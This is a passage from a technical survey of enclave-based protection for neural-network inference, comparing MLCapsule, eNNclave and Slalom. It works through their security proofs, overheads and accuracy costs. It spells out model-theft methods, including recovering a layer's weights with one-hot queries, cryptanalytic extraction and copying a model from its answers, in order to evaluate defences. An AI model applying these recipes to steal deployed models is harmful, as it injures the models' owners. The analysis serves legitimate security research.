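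Next, the challenger answers queries by running the model directly. The answers are the same as the enclave's, so the attacker sees no difference. Finally, the challenger replaces the encrypted weights with an encrypted zero. Nothing in the game uses the private key any more, so an attacker who noticed this replacement could also break the encryption. Adding up the chances of detection gives

attacker's advantage ≤ chance of forging an attestation + advantage in breaking the encryption

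and both terms are negligible by assumption.

The attacker in this game chooses only the inputs. On a real computer, the user also controls the service application that passes the encrypted weights and the architecture description to the enclave. They could submit an altered weights file, or an architecture with most of the layers missing. Sealing protects against the altered file because the enclave detects changes to sealed data. The enclave would have to authenticate the architecture description in the same way.

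### Stealing the network one layer at a time

The prototype differs from the program in the proof in a more serious way. The theorem covers an enclave that returns only the network's final answer, but in the prototype, as Hanzlik and colleagues describe it, each layer has its own enclave call, which takes an unencrypted input. The user can therefore read the values that pass between layers and call any single layer with any input, neither of which the attacker in the game can do.

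Schlögl and Böhme objected in 2020 that an attacker could work on each layer separately, dividing the theft of a large network into many small, easy problems. They knew of no analysis of how far such attacks could go.

They can be easy when a layer is purely linear. Suppose a dense layer has n inputs and the enclave call returns xᵀW + b, where W holds the weights and b the biases.

- An input of all zeros returns b.
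- An input with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere returns b plus row i of W.

After n + 1 queries to a layer with n inputs, the attacker has every weight and bias in it, exact up to rounding. For the layer with 4,096 inputs, this takes 4,097 queries at 0.097 seconds each, or less than seven minutes. VGG-16's first dense layer has 25,088 inputs, and extracting it would take about eight hours even if each query took as long as running the entire network. Attacks that use only the network's final outputs typically need tens of thousands of queries and produce only an approximate copy.

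Weights are even easier to extract from convolutional layers. If the input is zero except for a single 1 in one channel, the filter weights for that channel appear in the output around that pixel. An attacker could place one such pixel in each of 64 channels, far enough apart that the results do not overlap. For the 224 × 224 layer in the table, one 80-millisecond call would then reveal all 37,000 weights, along with the biases. The weights are easy to read out because a convolution uses each one at every position, which is also why protecting it adds little overhead.

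These figures are calculations for a call that returns the layer's output before any activation function. Neither paper reports carrying out such an attack. If the wrapped layer also applies ReLU, negative results come back as zero, so the attacker has to probe each input with both a positive and a negative number, each large enough in magnitude to outweigh the bias. This roughly doubles the number of queries.

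The calculations also assume that the enclave accepts any input to any layer and does not limit the number of calls. Charging for each call would make little difference, because 4,097 calls would cost about $6 at Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries.

### Closing the gap

The simplest fix is to keep the intermediate values inside the enclave. A single enclave call would take the input, still load the sealed weights one layer at a time, and return only the final answer, as in the program that the proof describes.

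Keeping intermediate results in the enclave between layers should add little overhead. VGG-16's largest are 12.8 MB each, so they fit in enclave memory, and the enclave would no longer have to copy them in and out. Schlögl and Böhme keep the data inside between the layers they protect, as do Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis in InferONNX.

A design that needs a separate call for each layer could encrypt the intermediate values instead. The enclave would have to label each encrypted result with its query and layer, and reject any result that arrived out of order. If encryption ran as fast as the prototype unseals weights, encrypting 12.8 MB would take roughly 18 milliseconds, and the next layer would then have to decrypt it.

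The enclave must both encrypt the values passed between layers and enforce the order in which the layers run. Without encryption, an attacker could run several thousand ordinary images and record each layer's inputs and outputs. Each image gives one linear equation in the weights for each output, and if the inputs are varied enough, these equations determine the weights. Even with encryption, an attacker who could skip or repeat layers could learn from how the final answer changed.

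### Counting queries

MLCapsule's query counter suits a provider that sells queries in advance. Hanzlik and colleagues compare this to Google's practice of selling queries in batches of 1,000. The enclave receives the query limit during setup and stores the count with its sealed data.

A user might try to reset the counter by creating a fresh enclave. This fails because the new enclave has no weights, and the provider supplies weights to each customer only once. The provider would still need a procedure for customers who replace their computers.

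Rollback is harder to prevent. The enclave accepts an old sealed file because the file is genuine and the enclave's own memory doesn't survive a restart.

A hardware counter that only goes up solves this if the enclave stores the counter's current value in the sealed file and rejects any file with an older value. The enclave must also update the counter before it releases an answer, or the user could read the answer and cut the power before the enclave records the query. Hanzlik and colleagues mention distributed software as an alternative, and Schlögl and Böhme suggest public ledgers, but both alternatives require a network connection.

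Hanzlik and colleagues also describe a way to charge for individual queries. The user sends the provider a cryptographic hash of the input, which does not reveal the input directly. The provider charges for the query and signs the hash, and the enclave answers only if it has a valid signature for that input. The hash must be collision-resistant, meaning nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. Otherwise, a user could pay for one query and use the same signature for both inputs.

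This method also makes rollback harmless, since an old signature only lets the user repeat a query they have already paid for. But the user has to be online for each new query, and the provider learns a little about the input. A provider that already has a copy of a photo can hash it and check whether the user has submitted it. Adding a secret random number to the input before hashing would prevent this.

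### Defences that run with the model

A user who sees only the model's final answers can still try to copy the model or learn about its training data. Hanzlik and colleagues therefore added three defences that run inside the enclave, two of their own and one by other researchers.

One of Hanzlik and colleagues' own defences detects attempts to work out how a network was built. An earlier attack, kennen-io, sends crafted images and infers details such as filter sizes and the training method from the answers. To detect this attack, they trained a small network on 4,500 crafted images and 4,500 ordinary pictures of handwritten digits. The network then classified 1,000 new images without error and added 0.83 milliseconds per query. They caution that kennen-io isn't designed to avoid detection, so a stealthier version could be much harder to detect. The defence is also of limited use in MLCapsule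 because the user can already read the architecture in the enclave program.

To detect model stealing, they used PRADA, a method by Juuti and colleagues. It stores queries that differ enough from earlier ones. With ordinary use this collection grows steadily, while an attacker's artificial queries tend to add little to it, so a change in growth suggests an attack. Every new query has to be compared with the whole collection, here 3,000 images:

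| Images | Time in the enclave (ms) | Time outside (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 28 × 28 | 35 | 2.6 |
| Small colour photos, 32 × 32 | 38 | 10.1 |
| Traffic signs, 215 × 215 | 2,200 | 440 |

For the traffic signs, the check takes almost twice as long as VGG-16 itself, probably because the 3,000 images contain 416 million numbers, which would overflow the enclave's memory even at one byte each. Rollback also undermines this defence, because a user who restores an old file erases the record of recent queries. Hanzlik and colleagues argue that a provider could identify and expel attackers, since each enclave belongs to a known customer. But an offline enclave can only refuse to answer, because it has no way to report an attacker to the provider.

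Their other defence addresses membership inference. Networks tend to be more confident about records from their training data, so the enclave makes confident answers look less certain. It replaces the list of class probabilities P with

P′ = (1 − cα)P + cαT

where T is the share of each class in the training data and c sets the strength of the defence. The value α runs from 0, when the network considers all classes equally likely, to 1, when it is certain of one. Confident answers therefore change the most.

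Hanzlik and colleagues tested this defence on a VGG-16 trained to recognise 100 types of object. Without it, an attack based on confidence scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With c close to 0.5, the attack's score fell to almost 0.5. The defence took 0.026 milliseconds and left the predicted labels, and so the accuracy, unchanged. It does not protect against the attack by Choquette-Choo and colleagues, which uses only the labels.

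## eNNclave: public early layers outside, private last layers inside

eNNclave runs most of a network as ordinary TensorFlow code and puts only the last few layers in an SGX enclave. Whether this is safe depends on how the provider trained the network. Write the network as

h(x) = g(f(x))

where f is the public backbone and g is the private part. The provider downloads f, freezes it, and trains only g on the private data. Since f stays identical to the published file, an attacker who copies it from the user's laptop learns only which published network the provider chose.

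The provider has to freeze everything stored in the backbone. Many modern networks, though not VGG-16, contain normalisation layers that keep running averages of the data they process. These averages would pick up traces of the private data if the provider let them update. The provider can check for mistakes by comparing every number in the frozen layers with the published file.

Under this argument, a provider who retrains the last few convolutional layers to gain accuracy must also move those layers into the enclave. Schlögl and Böhme mention that a provider could instead retrain more layers than the enclave protects, but they know of no precise way to measure how much this would leak. MLCapsule places no conditions on training because it protects every layer.

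### From a TensorFlow file to an enclave

The eNNclave toolchain converts a trained model in four steps:

1. Cutting. A tool reads the saved TensorFlow model and removes the last k layers. The provider chooses k.

2. Generating code. The tool writes a C function that runs the removed layers in order, using C versions of the TensorFlow operations that Schlögl and Böhme wrote by hand. It knows the size of every layer, so it writes the sizes directly into the code. A compiler then turns the code into an SGX enclave.

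3. Sealing. The tool extracts the private weights and encrypts them. In a real deployment the provider would send them after attestation. The prototype skips this and seals the weights straight to disk.

4. Reconnecting. The tool saves a new TensorFlow model in which a single special layer replaces the k removed ones. When TensorFlow reaches this layer during a query, it passes the data to the enclave and waits for the answer.

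Schlögl and Böhme had 120 MB of enclave memory available, enough for roughly 31 million 32-bit numbers. They decided against paging, partly because the pattern of page requests could reveal something about the weights. Their generated code uses three reusable buffers instead.

One buffer holds weights. The enclave loads and decrypts a layer's weights into it, computes the layer, and overwrites them with the next layer's. The other two hold results. A layer reads its input from one and writes its output to the other, and the next layer does the reverse. A single result buffer would not work, because a matrix multiplication needs its whole input until it has computed the last output. SGX also copies the data from the public layers into the enclave, so the total is

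memory ≈ weights of the largest layer + 2 × largest intermediate result + input to the first private layer

An example in the paper's appendix has a dense layer with 7,936 inputs and 600 outputs. Including biases, the layer has 7,936 × 600 + 600 = 4,762,200 parameters, so the weight buffer takes 19 MB. Each result buffer holds only 600 numbers, or 2.4 KB.

The largest layer still has to fit in the enclave. The standard first dense layer of VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16, takes 411 MB, so Schlögl and Böhme reduced it from 4,096 outputs to 800, which takes 80 MB. Their VGG-16 instead uses a pooling layer that averages each of the last 512 channels over the whole image, so the first dense layer has 512 inputs rather than 25,088. This version has about 14 million public weights and 5 million private ones, compared with 138 million in the standard network.

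The prototype handles only networks in which each layer feeds the next. It does not support ResNets, whose connections skip over layers.

### The cost in time

Schlögl and Böhme timed inference on single images on a desktop with an eight-core Intel Core i7-9700, averaging 20 runs. They recommend putting the last five layers of VGG-16 in the enclave. These are three dense layers, plus two dropout layers that do nothing after training.

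| Layers of VGG-16 in the enclave | TensorFlow (s) | Enclave computation (s) | Starting the enclave (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.074 | – | – | 0.074 |
| Last dense layer | 0.074 | 0.011 | 0.774 | 0.859 |
| All three dense layers (recommended) | 0.073 | 0.460 | 0.780 | 1.313 |
| Dense layers, pooling and one convolution | 0.070 | 4.117 | 0.774 | 4.961 |
| All 24 layers | 0.024 | 124.5 | 0.780 | 125.3 |

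With the recommended split, processing an image takes almost 18 times as long as in unprotected TensorFlow. More than half of that time is spent starting the enclave, which a program that stays open has to do only once. After that, each image takes about 0.53 seconds, or 7 times as long as without protection.

The text model, which predicts star ratings from Amazon reviews, takes 0.018 seconds unprotected. With its last six layers in the enclave, it is 65 times slower if the enclave's startup time is counted and 23 times slower if it isn't (about 21 using the rounded times in the paper's table). Schlögl and Böhme argue that a company's spam filter would check many messages each time it started the enclave, and that ten times the hardware may be acceptable for confidential email. But splitting saves little with this model, because it is small enough to run almost entirely in the enclave. That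 takes about 0.57 seconds per review once the enclave is running, compared with 0.39 for the split version.

### Why 125 seconds is misleading

Once the enclave is running, VGG-16 takes 0.53 seconds when split, compared with 124.5 seconds when run entirely inside the enclave. Most of this more than 200-fold difference comes from the enclave's convolution code, which Schlögl and Böhme did not optimise for the processor's cache.

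Hanzlik and colleagues timed MLCapsule's convolutions of the same sizes inside an enclave on an older processor, so their timings show how slow eNNclave's convolutions are. Each eNNclave time below is the increase in enclave time when one more convolution moves inside.

| Convolution in VGG-16 | eNNclave (s) | MLCapsule (s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 channels, 224 × 224 | 15.3 | 0.080 | 190 |
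| 512 channels, 28 × 28 | 14.8 | 0.061 | 240 |
| 512 channels, 14 × 14 | 3.6 | 0.030 | 120 |

The first two convolutions each require 1.85 billion multiplications, and the third requires a quarter as many. eNNclave's times are nearly proportional to these counts, at about 8 nanoseconds, or 24 processor cycles, per multiplication. MLCapsule's code completes several multiplications per cycle. Both programs ran in SGX enclaves, so the enclave itself cannot be the cause of the difference in speed.

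The dense layers are slow too. eNNclave's 5 million private weights take 0.46 seconds, or about 92 nanoseconds each, while MLCapsule's largest measured dense layer needed about 6 nanoseconds per weight, including decryption. eNNclave's C code may step through the weight matrix in an order that causes frequent cache misses. Loading the weights is probably not the main cause. The convolutions at 28 × 28 and 14 × 14 have equally many weights, but the 28 × 28 one covers four times as many positions and took slightly more than four times as long. A substantial fixed loading time would have brought that ratio below four.

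MLCapsule's speeds allow a rough estimate of how much time splitting would save with efficient enclave code. VGG-16's 13 convolutions would take about 0.6 seconds in the enclave, assuming that the time for layers Hanzlik and colleagues did not measure is proportional to the number of multiplications. The private dense layers would take about 0.03 seconds. The whole network would therefore take about 0.63 seconds in the enclave. The split version would take about 0.10 seconds, including 0.073 in TensorFlow. Splitting would make the network about 6 times faster, rather than 200 times. Part of that speedup probably comes from TensorFlow's use of several processor cores, while the enclave code runs on one.

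### Comparison with MLCapsule

MLCapsule reportedly ran a full-sized VGG-16 with every layer protected in 1.145 seconds, less than eNNclave needed for its first image with only the dense layers protected. The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | eNNclave | MLCapsule |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Core i7-9700, 3.0 GHz, eight cores | Core i7-6700, 3.4 GHz, four cores |
| Network | VGG-16 with about 19 million weights | VGG-16 with 138 million weights |
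| Protected weights | About 5 million | All |
| Code in the enclave | Plain C | C++ with the optimised Eigen library |
| Unprotected baseline | TensorFlow, 0.074 s | The same C++ library, 0.736 s |
| Protected, enclave already running | 0.533 s | 1.145 s |
| Slowdown | 7.2 | 1.55 |

eNNclave is faster in absolute terms once its enclave is running, but MLCapsule has the smaller slowdown. The baselines explain this. Both networks have the same convolutions, which account for nearly all the arithmetic, yet TensorFlow finished in a tenth of the time that MLCapsule's library needed outside the enclave. Measured against TensorFlow's 0.074 seconds, MLCapsule would be about 15 times slower. The 1.145 seconds is also doubtful, because the network's largest layer does not fit in enclave memory.

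These experiments therefore do not establish which design is faster. The per-layer timings suggest that a well-written eNNclave would be faster than a well-written MLCapsule on a computer with several cores, and by a larger margin if a fast GPU ran the public layers. Schlögl and Böhme did not demonstrate the benefit of a GPU, because theirs took 1.233 seconds to process a single image and they ran everything on the CPU instead.

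eNNclave has one clear security advantage: it is not open to the layer-by-layer extraction that threatens the MLCapsule prototype.

### The cost in accuracy

Freezing the backbone may lower accuracy because its layers cannot adapt to the private task. To measure the loss, Schlögl and Böhme trained each network twice on the same private data, once with every layer trainable and once with the backbone frozen.

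| Data used to train the backbone | Private task | All layers trained | Backbone frozen | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, general photos | Recognising 67 types of indoor scene | 59.7% | 57.1% | 2.6 |
| Places, photos of scenes | Recognising 67 types of indoor scene | 62.9% | 60.1% | 2.8 |
| Amazon book reviews | Rating CD and vinyl reviews | 48.5% | 47.0% | 1.5 |

The choice of backbone mattered about as much as whether it was frozen. The frozen Places network was slightly more accurate than the ImageNet network with all its layers retrained, so a provider may be able to recover the accuracy lost to freezing by finding a public network closer to the task. The text result is weak evidence because the test set had only 200 reviews, so a 1.5-point difference is three reviews.

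Zhang and colleagues report a far larger loss of accuracy. They proposed a rival design, TEESlice, which also freezes a public backbone but adds small private layers throughout it. To compare it with eNNclave, they kept only the last layer of each network private and replaced the rest with a public backbone. Accuracy fell by 34% on average over three image networks and four datasets. They left eNNclave out of their attack experiments because they considered this loss too large.

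The figure of 34% may be a mistake. Zhang and colleagues describe it as about ten times TEESlice's own loss, which they give as 0.34%, and ten times that is 3.4%. A loss of 3.4% would also fit eNNclave's own results, which work out to losses of 3% to 4.5% of the original accuracy. However, an extended version of the paper, *TEESlice* (2024), repeats both the 34% and the "about 10×" after adding two more networks, and it lists accuracy as eNNclave's main limitation.

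If the 34% figure is correct, the test setup may explain it. Zhang and colleagues adapted only one private layer, while eNNclave's VGG-16 has three.

More recent results suggest that such a large loss is unusual. *Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division into a frozen public backbone and a private last part, but protects the private part with homomorphic encryption instead of an enclave. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, Gecko reached 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.6% for fully encrypted networks of similar size. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it reached 78.4%.

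Gecko's private part reads features from about 50 points in the backbone, so it gets more information than eNNclave's. But when Wei and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the final layer of the same backbone, it reached 76.7% on CIFAR-100. A smaller network that Zhang and colleagues trained in full reached 79.9%. The backbones differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training only the classifier loses a few points of accuracy. A provider whose data is very different from any public dataset could lose much more.

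### The attacker knows the private network's input

Because the backbone is frozen, the public layers contain no private information, but the private layers may still be easier to steal than they would be inside a fully hidden network.

In the recommended split of VGG-16, the enclave call takes 512 numbers, one for each channel of the last convolution. The attacker has the backbone and can compute the 512 numbers that any image produces. They can also skip the image and send any numbers they like, because the enclave cannot verify where its input came from. The attacker therefore targets three dense layers with 512 inputs, instead of 16 layers of weights with 150,000 inputs.

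Exact extraction attacks work best on small dense networks. A network with ReLU activations behaves like a linear function until one of its neurons switches on or off, at which point the slope of the output changes. An attacker who finds enough of a neuron's switching points can calculate its weights.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an attack of this type in which the number of queries and the computing time grow only polynomially with the size of the network. It worked on a network with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. The attack needs the network's exact numerical outputs, so returning only a label would block it. The example enclave code in eNNclave's appendix copies the last layer's raw output to the caller, although Schlögl and Böhme assume elsewhere that users see only a class label. A provider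 would have to make sure the enclave returns only the label.

Returning only labels may not be enough to protect the weights. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) reports recovering nearly a million parameters from a network with four hidden layers, using only the predicted classes. The attack uses the shape of the boundaries between classes.

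*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes how widely this applies. A single neuron that is almost always on can stop the attack, because the attacker has to see it switch off to recover its weights, and the chance of seeing that shrinks exponentially as networks get deeper. But eNNclave's private part has only two hidden layers, so depth gives it little protection. Its 5 million weights, several times the number in either demonstration, are a bigger obstacle.

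None of these demonstrations targeted an enclave, so the risk to eNNclave is plausible but untested. Schlögl and Böhme define a successful attack as one that learns the private weights faster than repeated black-box queries would. They leave black-box attacks on partly known networks to future work.

At 0.46 seconds per enclave call, an attacker could make about 188,000 queries a day. Faster enclave code would speed up attackers and honest users equally. A query limit inside the enclave would slow the attack, but the prototype has none. Moving the backbone into the enclave would force the attacker to use real images, but it would also bring back the slowdown that eNNclave was designed to avoid.

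An attacker who knows the backbone can also fool the model more easily. *Headless Horseman* (2020) studies attackers who know which public feature extractor a classifier uses but cannot see its private last layer. They can alter an image slightly so that its features change a lot, and the hidden layer then often misclassifies it. They do not need to know what classes the model distinguishes. This matters for Schlögl and Böhme's example of face recognition on company laptops, where a thief may care more about getting past the login than about copying the model.

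### Do public layers make copying easier?

An attacker can also train an approximate copy from the model's answers, and starting from a public backbone helps. In *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (2021), a copy that started from public ImageNet weights reached 78.1% accuracy after 10,000 queries, compared with 78.4% for the original. Copies with other starting weights reached at most 24%. The attack was easier because the original returned full probabilities and the attacker had images from the same dataset. Anyone can download ImageNet weights and use them in the same way against a model on a server, so this risk did not originate with eNNclave.

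Wei and colleagues tested whether the exposed layers give an attacker anything beyond this. Their target was a Gecko model that recognises 101 types of object with 95.5% accuracy. The attacker sent it unrelated public photos, collected the class probabilities, and trained a copy in one of three ways:

| How the attacker used Gecko's public layers | Accuracy of the copy after 6,400 queries |
|---|---|
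| Started from the public backbone and retrained everything | 85.7% |
| Froze the backbone and trained only the layers after it | 83.4% |
| Froze the complete public part and trained only the last layer | 55.8% |

With 200 or more queries, reusing the exact public layers gave the attacker no advantage. The attacker did better by starting from those layers and changing them. But all three copies began with public weights, so the experiment does not measure how much the attacker gains from having any public backbone.

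A second experiment is less favorable to eNNclave. Gecko's private part receives features from early, middle and late layers of the backbone, compressed by fixed random projections (multiplication by random numbers that anyone may know). Wei and colleagues compared this with a simpler version that uses only the backbone's final features, as eNNclave does. Copies of the simpler version made with 200 to 5,000 queries were 19 to 27 percentage points more accurate than copies of Gecko.

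They call this a feature-space shortcut. The final layers of a backbone have discarded most of the detail in an image and kept what helps tell objects apart, so the attacker has a simpler relationship to learn. In a related test, copies of the model with the most features were 26 to 29 points less accurate than copies of the model with the fewest. The simpler version in the first comparison still had about 100,000 features, while eNNclave's VGG-16 has 512, so it may be even easier to copy.

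The gap may be partly due to how Wei and colleagues built the copies. Each copy had the same structure as its target, so an attacker copying Gecko had to fit a last layer with about 100,000 inputs using at most a few thousand answers. A simpler copy might have done better. Wei and colleagues also assumed that every input comes from a real image, but an eNNclave attacker can send freely chosen features.

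The results support freezing the backbone. When Wei and colleagues instead exposed part of a privately trained network, copies made with 5,000 queries were 43 to 44 points more accurate than when the whole network was hidden.

Dividing the network also saves more time with encryption than with an enclave. Gecko classified a CIFAR-10 image in about one second, while two systems that encrypt a whole network of similar size took 145 and 188 seconds.

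An enclave could use Gecko's richer features with moderate overhead. With 104,000 features, a one-layer classifier for the 67 indoor scenes would have 7 million weights and take up 28 MB, well within the memory of an early SGX chip. The input to each enclave call would grow from 2 KB to about 0.4 MB. eNNclave's toolchain would need changes because it cuts a network at a single point and cannot collect features from several layers.

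## Slalom: hidden inputs, visible weights, and matrix products on the GPU

eNNclave divides a network by depth, with the early layers outside the enclave and the last ones inside. Slalom divides it by type of operation. An untrusted GPU computes every linear layer, and the enclave computes everything between them, which in VGG-16 is only about 1.5% of the work. The enclave also hides the data it sends to the GPU and checks the results that come back.

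Tramèr and Boneh designed Slalom for cloud servers whose operators may see the weights but not the user's input. Slalom also checks the matrix products computed on the GPU, because an operator could otherwise save money by secretly running a smaller model.

Each linear layer takes five steps:

1. The enclave adds secret random numbers to the layer's input and sends the sum to the GPU.
2. The GPU multiplies the sum by the weights and returns the product.
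3. The enclave removes the effect of the random numbers.
4. The enclave checks that the result is correct.
5. The enclave applies the activation function, which gives the input to the next layer.

Steps 1 and 3 are called blinding, and the enclave can skip them if only the correctness of the answer matters. Step 4 uses a method that Freivalds published in 1977.

### Blinding

Blinding relies on a property of linear layers: f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). Before an input arrives, the enclave draws a list of random numbers r, as long as the layer's input, and computes u = f(r). When the input x arrives:

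- the enclave sends x + r;
- the GPU returns f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) = f(x) + u;
- the enclave subtracts u and is left with f(x).

Activation functions lack this property. ReLU(−5 + 8) is 3, but ReLU(−5) + ReLU(8) is 8. The enclave therefore has to compute activations itself, on unblinded numbers.

With ordinary numbers, x + r would still reveal something about x. Suppose a pixel lies between 0 and 255 and r between 0 and 1,000. If the GPU receives 1,200, the operator knows that the pixel is at least 200. Slalom avoids this by computing modulo a prime number p, which means dividing every result by p and keeping only the remainder. If r is equally likely to be any number from 0 to p − 1, then so is x + r, whatever x is. This is a one-time pad, which reveals nothing about x. In practice the enclave generates r from a short secret seed, so the guarantee also depends on the quality of the random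 number generator. An early version of *DarKnight* (2020), a related system, used ordinary floating-point numbers and could only limit the leak, to at most one bit for a one-megapixel image.

Take p = 101, the input x = (3, 5) and a layer with the weights

| W | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 4 | 3 |

The correct output is (3 × 2 + 5 × 4, 3 × 1 + 5 × 3) = (26, 18).

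- In advance, the enclave draws r = (60, 99) and computes u = (516, 357), which is (11, 54) modulo 101.
- It sends x + r = (63, 104), or (63, 3).
- The GPU returns (138, 72), or (37, 72).
- The enclave subtracts u and gets (26, 18).

Weights and inputs are fractions, so Slalom multiplies them by 2⁸ = 256 and rounds them to whole numbers. After each layer, the enclave divides by 256 to restore the scale. The prime must be larger than any value in the network, or results would wrap around. Tramèr and Boneh chose p = 2²⁴ − 3, about 16.8 million, because standard 32-bit floating-point numbers, which processors handle quickly, can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly. Whole numbers also avoid rounding errors, so subtracting u leaves no residue. The conversion lowered VGG-16's accuracy from 71.0% to 70.6% and ResNet-50's from 76.9% to 76.4%.

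### Checking the GPU's answer

Freivalds' check tests whether a matrix C is the product of matrices A and B without computing that product. It draws a random vector s and compares Cs with A(Bs). For n × n matrices, this takes three matrix-vector products, or 3n² multiplications, while computing AB by the standard method takes n³.

A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, some row d of C − AB has a non-zero entry, say in position j. C then passes only if d·s = 0. For any choice of the other entries of s, exactly one value of sⱼ modulo p satisfies this equation. If the enclave draws sⱼ at random from a set of N values, a wrong C therefore passes with a probability of at most 1/N. The modulus p must be prime, since otherwise several values of sⱼ could satisfy the equation.

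When a dense layer processes a single input, A has only one row, the input x, and B is the weight matrix W. Computing Ws would then take as many multiplications as computing the layer itself. But the weights stay the same from one query to the next, so the enclave can compute t = Ws once, in advance. If the GPU returns y, the enclave checks whether

y·s = x·t

A correct y passes the check because y·s = (xᵀW)s = x·(Ws) = x·t. Computing y·s requires one multiplication for each number in y, and computing x·t requires one for each number in x, for a total of |x| + |y|.

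In the example above, let s = (7, 20). Then t = (2 × 7 + 1 × 20, 4 × 7 + 3 × 20) = (34, 88). The correct output gives 26 × 7 + 18 × 20 = 542, and the input gives 3 × 34 + 5 × 88 = 542, so both are 37 modulo 101. If the GPU's answer led to the output (26, 19) instead, that output would give 562, or 57 modulo 101, and the enclave would reject the answer.

The check saves nothing for a 2 × 2 matrix because checking and computing both take four multiplications. For a dense layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, checking takes 8,192 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million to compute the output. For VGG-16's convolution with 64 channels at 224 × 224 pixels, checking takes 6.4 million, compared with 1.85 billion.

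The enclave also no longer needs to hold the weights, only s and the vector t for each layer. For VGG-16, this reduces the data from 550 MB to 36 MB, which fits in an early SGX enclave. The enclave can use the same s for every layer and query because neither s nor t ever leaves it. The chance that at least one error goes undetected grows at most in proportion to the number of checks.

Tramèr and Boneh ran the check twice per layer, drawing the entries of s from about a million values. A wrong result for one layer then has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing. For a 50-layer network, the operator's chance of getting a wrong answer accepted is less than 1 in 22 billion.

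### Speed on SGX with a TITAN XP

When Slalom only checked the GPU's results, it processed 6 to 20 times as many images per second as an enclave running the whole network, and 4 to 11 times as many when it also blinded the inputs. Tramèr and Boneh used the same single-threaded enclave and TITAN XP GPU as in their "50 times" comparison.

| Network | Checking only | Blinding only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
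| VGG-16 | 20.3 | 13.0 | 10.7 |
| MobileNet, simplified | 6.4 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| MobileNet, standard | 3.6 | – | – |
| ResNets with 18 to 152 layers | 6.6–14.4 | – | 4.4–9.0 |

The standard MobileNet falls below the advertised range because it does few multiplications per layer, so outsourcing them saves less. The simplified version drops the activation between the two halves of each separable convolution, which lets the enclave check both halves at once. The ResNet figures with blinding come from a preliminary version that performed all the necessary operations but did not use correctly constructed values of u.

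VGG-16 gained the most, partly because its weights overflow the enclave's memory in the baseline but not in Slalom. But memory isn't the main reason for the speedup. Tramèr and Boneh repeated the experiment on the same processor without SGX, where nothing overflows, and VGG-16 still ran 19.5 times faster with checking alone and 8.1 times faster with both checking and blinding. A newer enclave with plenty of memory should therefore also benefit, although one that used many processor cores would start from a faster baseline.

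Slalom remains much slower than an unprotected GPU. Even with a 3.6-fold speedup, MobileNet reaches about 58 images a second, compared with 900 on the GPU alone. The GPU accounts for at most 10% of Slalom's running time, so a faster GPU would barely help. The enclave spends the rest blinding and unblinding data, checking the GPU's results and computing activations.

Narra, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Inference in Machine Learning Services Using Trusted Execution Environments*, timed blinding and unblinding on a newer processor. Each operation took about 4 milliseconds for 6 MB of data. VGG-16 produces about 47 MB of intermediate data, so doing both took about 62 milliseconds per image. On their machine, Slalom was about 10 times slower than the unprotected GPU.

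All this data also has to travel between the processors after every layer. Tramèr and Boneh put the traffic at over 50 MB per image for VGG-16. Their layer sizes imply that 9.1 million numbers are sent to the GPU and 13.6 million are sent back, which would be about 90 MB at four bytes each. The two processors therefore have to be in the same machine, so a phone, for example, could not use Slalom to outsource its linear layers to a distant GPU.

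### Preparation for every input

The enclave prepares for checking only once per model, but it must prepare for blinding for every input. Computing u = f(r) takes the same number of multiplications as computing f(x), and the enclave must do it without the GPU because an operator who knew r could remove the blinding. *Slalom at the Carnival* (Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues, 2024) points out that preparing and answering a query together take longer than running the whole network in the enclave.

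The speedups with blinding are therefore measured only from when the input arrives. A server under constant load would process fewer images with blinding than without Slalom. Tramèr and Boneh recommend this two-stage approach for inputs that arrive irregularly and need fast processing. A clinic that uploads all its scans in the morning could benefit, because the enclave could prepare overnight. If more scans arrive than expected, the prepared numbers run out and the advantage disappears.

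The preparation also takes up storage on the server, because the enclave can regenerate r from its seed but needs a stored copy of u for every layer. For VGG-16, these copies take up about 54 MB per image, which the enclave encrypts and keeps in ordinary memory or on a fast disk. Preparing for 1,000 images would take up about 54 GB.

Bruhns and colleagues also found that the Slalom prototype computes u outside the enclave. Tramèr and Boneh had acknowledged in a code comment that this was "obviously insecure" and that they did it for simplicity. This shortcut does not affect the measured query times, but the experiments leave out the time needed to compute u inside SGX.

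Bruhns and colleagues propose moving most of the preparation to the GPU. The GPU applies the layer to a public collection of random vectors. The enclave then picks a secret subset of them, adds up the vectors to get r, and adds up the corresponding outputs to get u. This replaces the enclave's multiplications with additions, which they say speeds up preparation by 2.2 to 11 times. The blinding's security now depends on the difficulty of the subset-sum problem (here, working out which vectors the enclave added) and on parameters large enough for the sums to look random. The blinding is therefore no longer a perfect one-time pad, even with an ideal random number generator.

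### Why the weights stay visible

Slalom does not hide the weights from the machine's owner, because the GPU must hold them to multiply by them. A provider that shipped its model to users' laptops with Slalom would give every user white-box access.

Blinding the weights in the same way as the inputs does not work. Suppose the GPU holds W + Q, where Q is a matrix of secret random numbers, and receives the blinded input z = x + r. It returns

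zᵀ(W + Q) = xᵀW + rᵀW + zᵀQ

The enclave can prepare rᵀW in advance, but not zᵀQ, because z depends on the input. Computing zᵀQ takes as many multiplications as the layer itself, so the enclave would gain nothing from using the GPU. Hiding the weights as well requires either a mask whose effect the enclave can remove with little computation, or several machines whose operators do not collude.

### Goten, DarKnight and Origami

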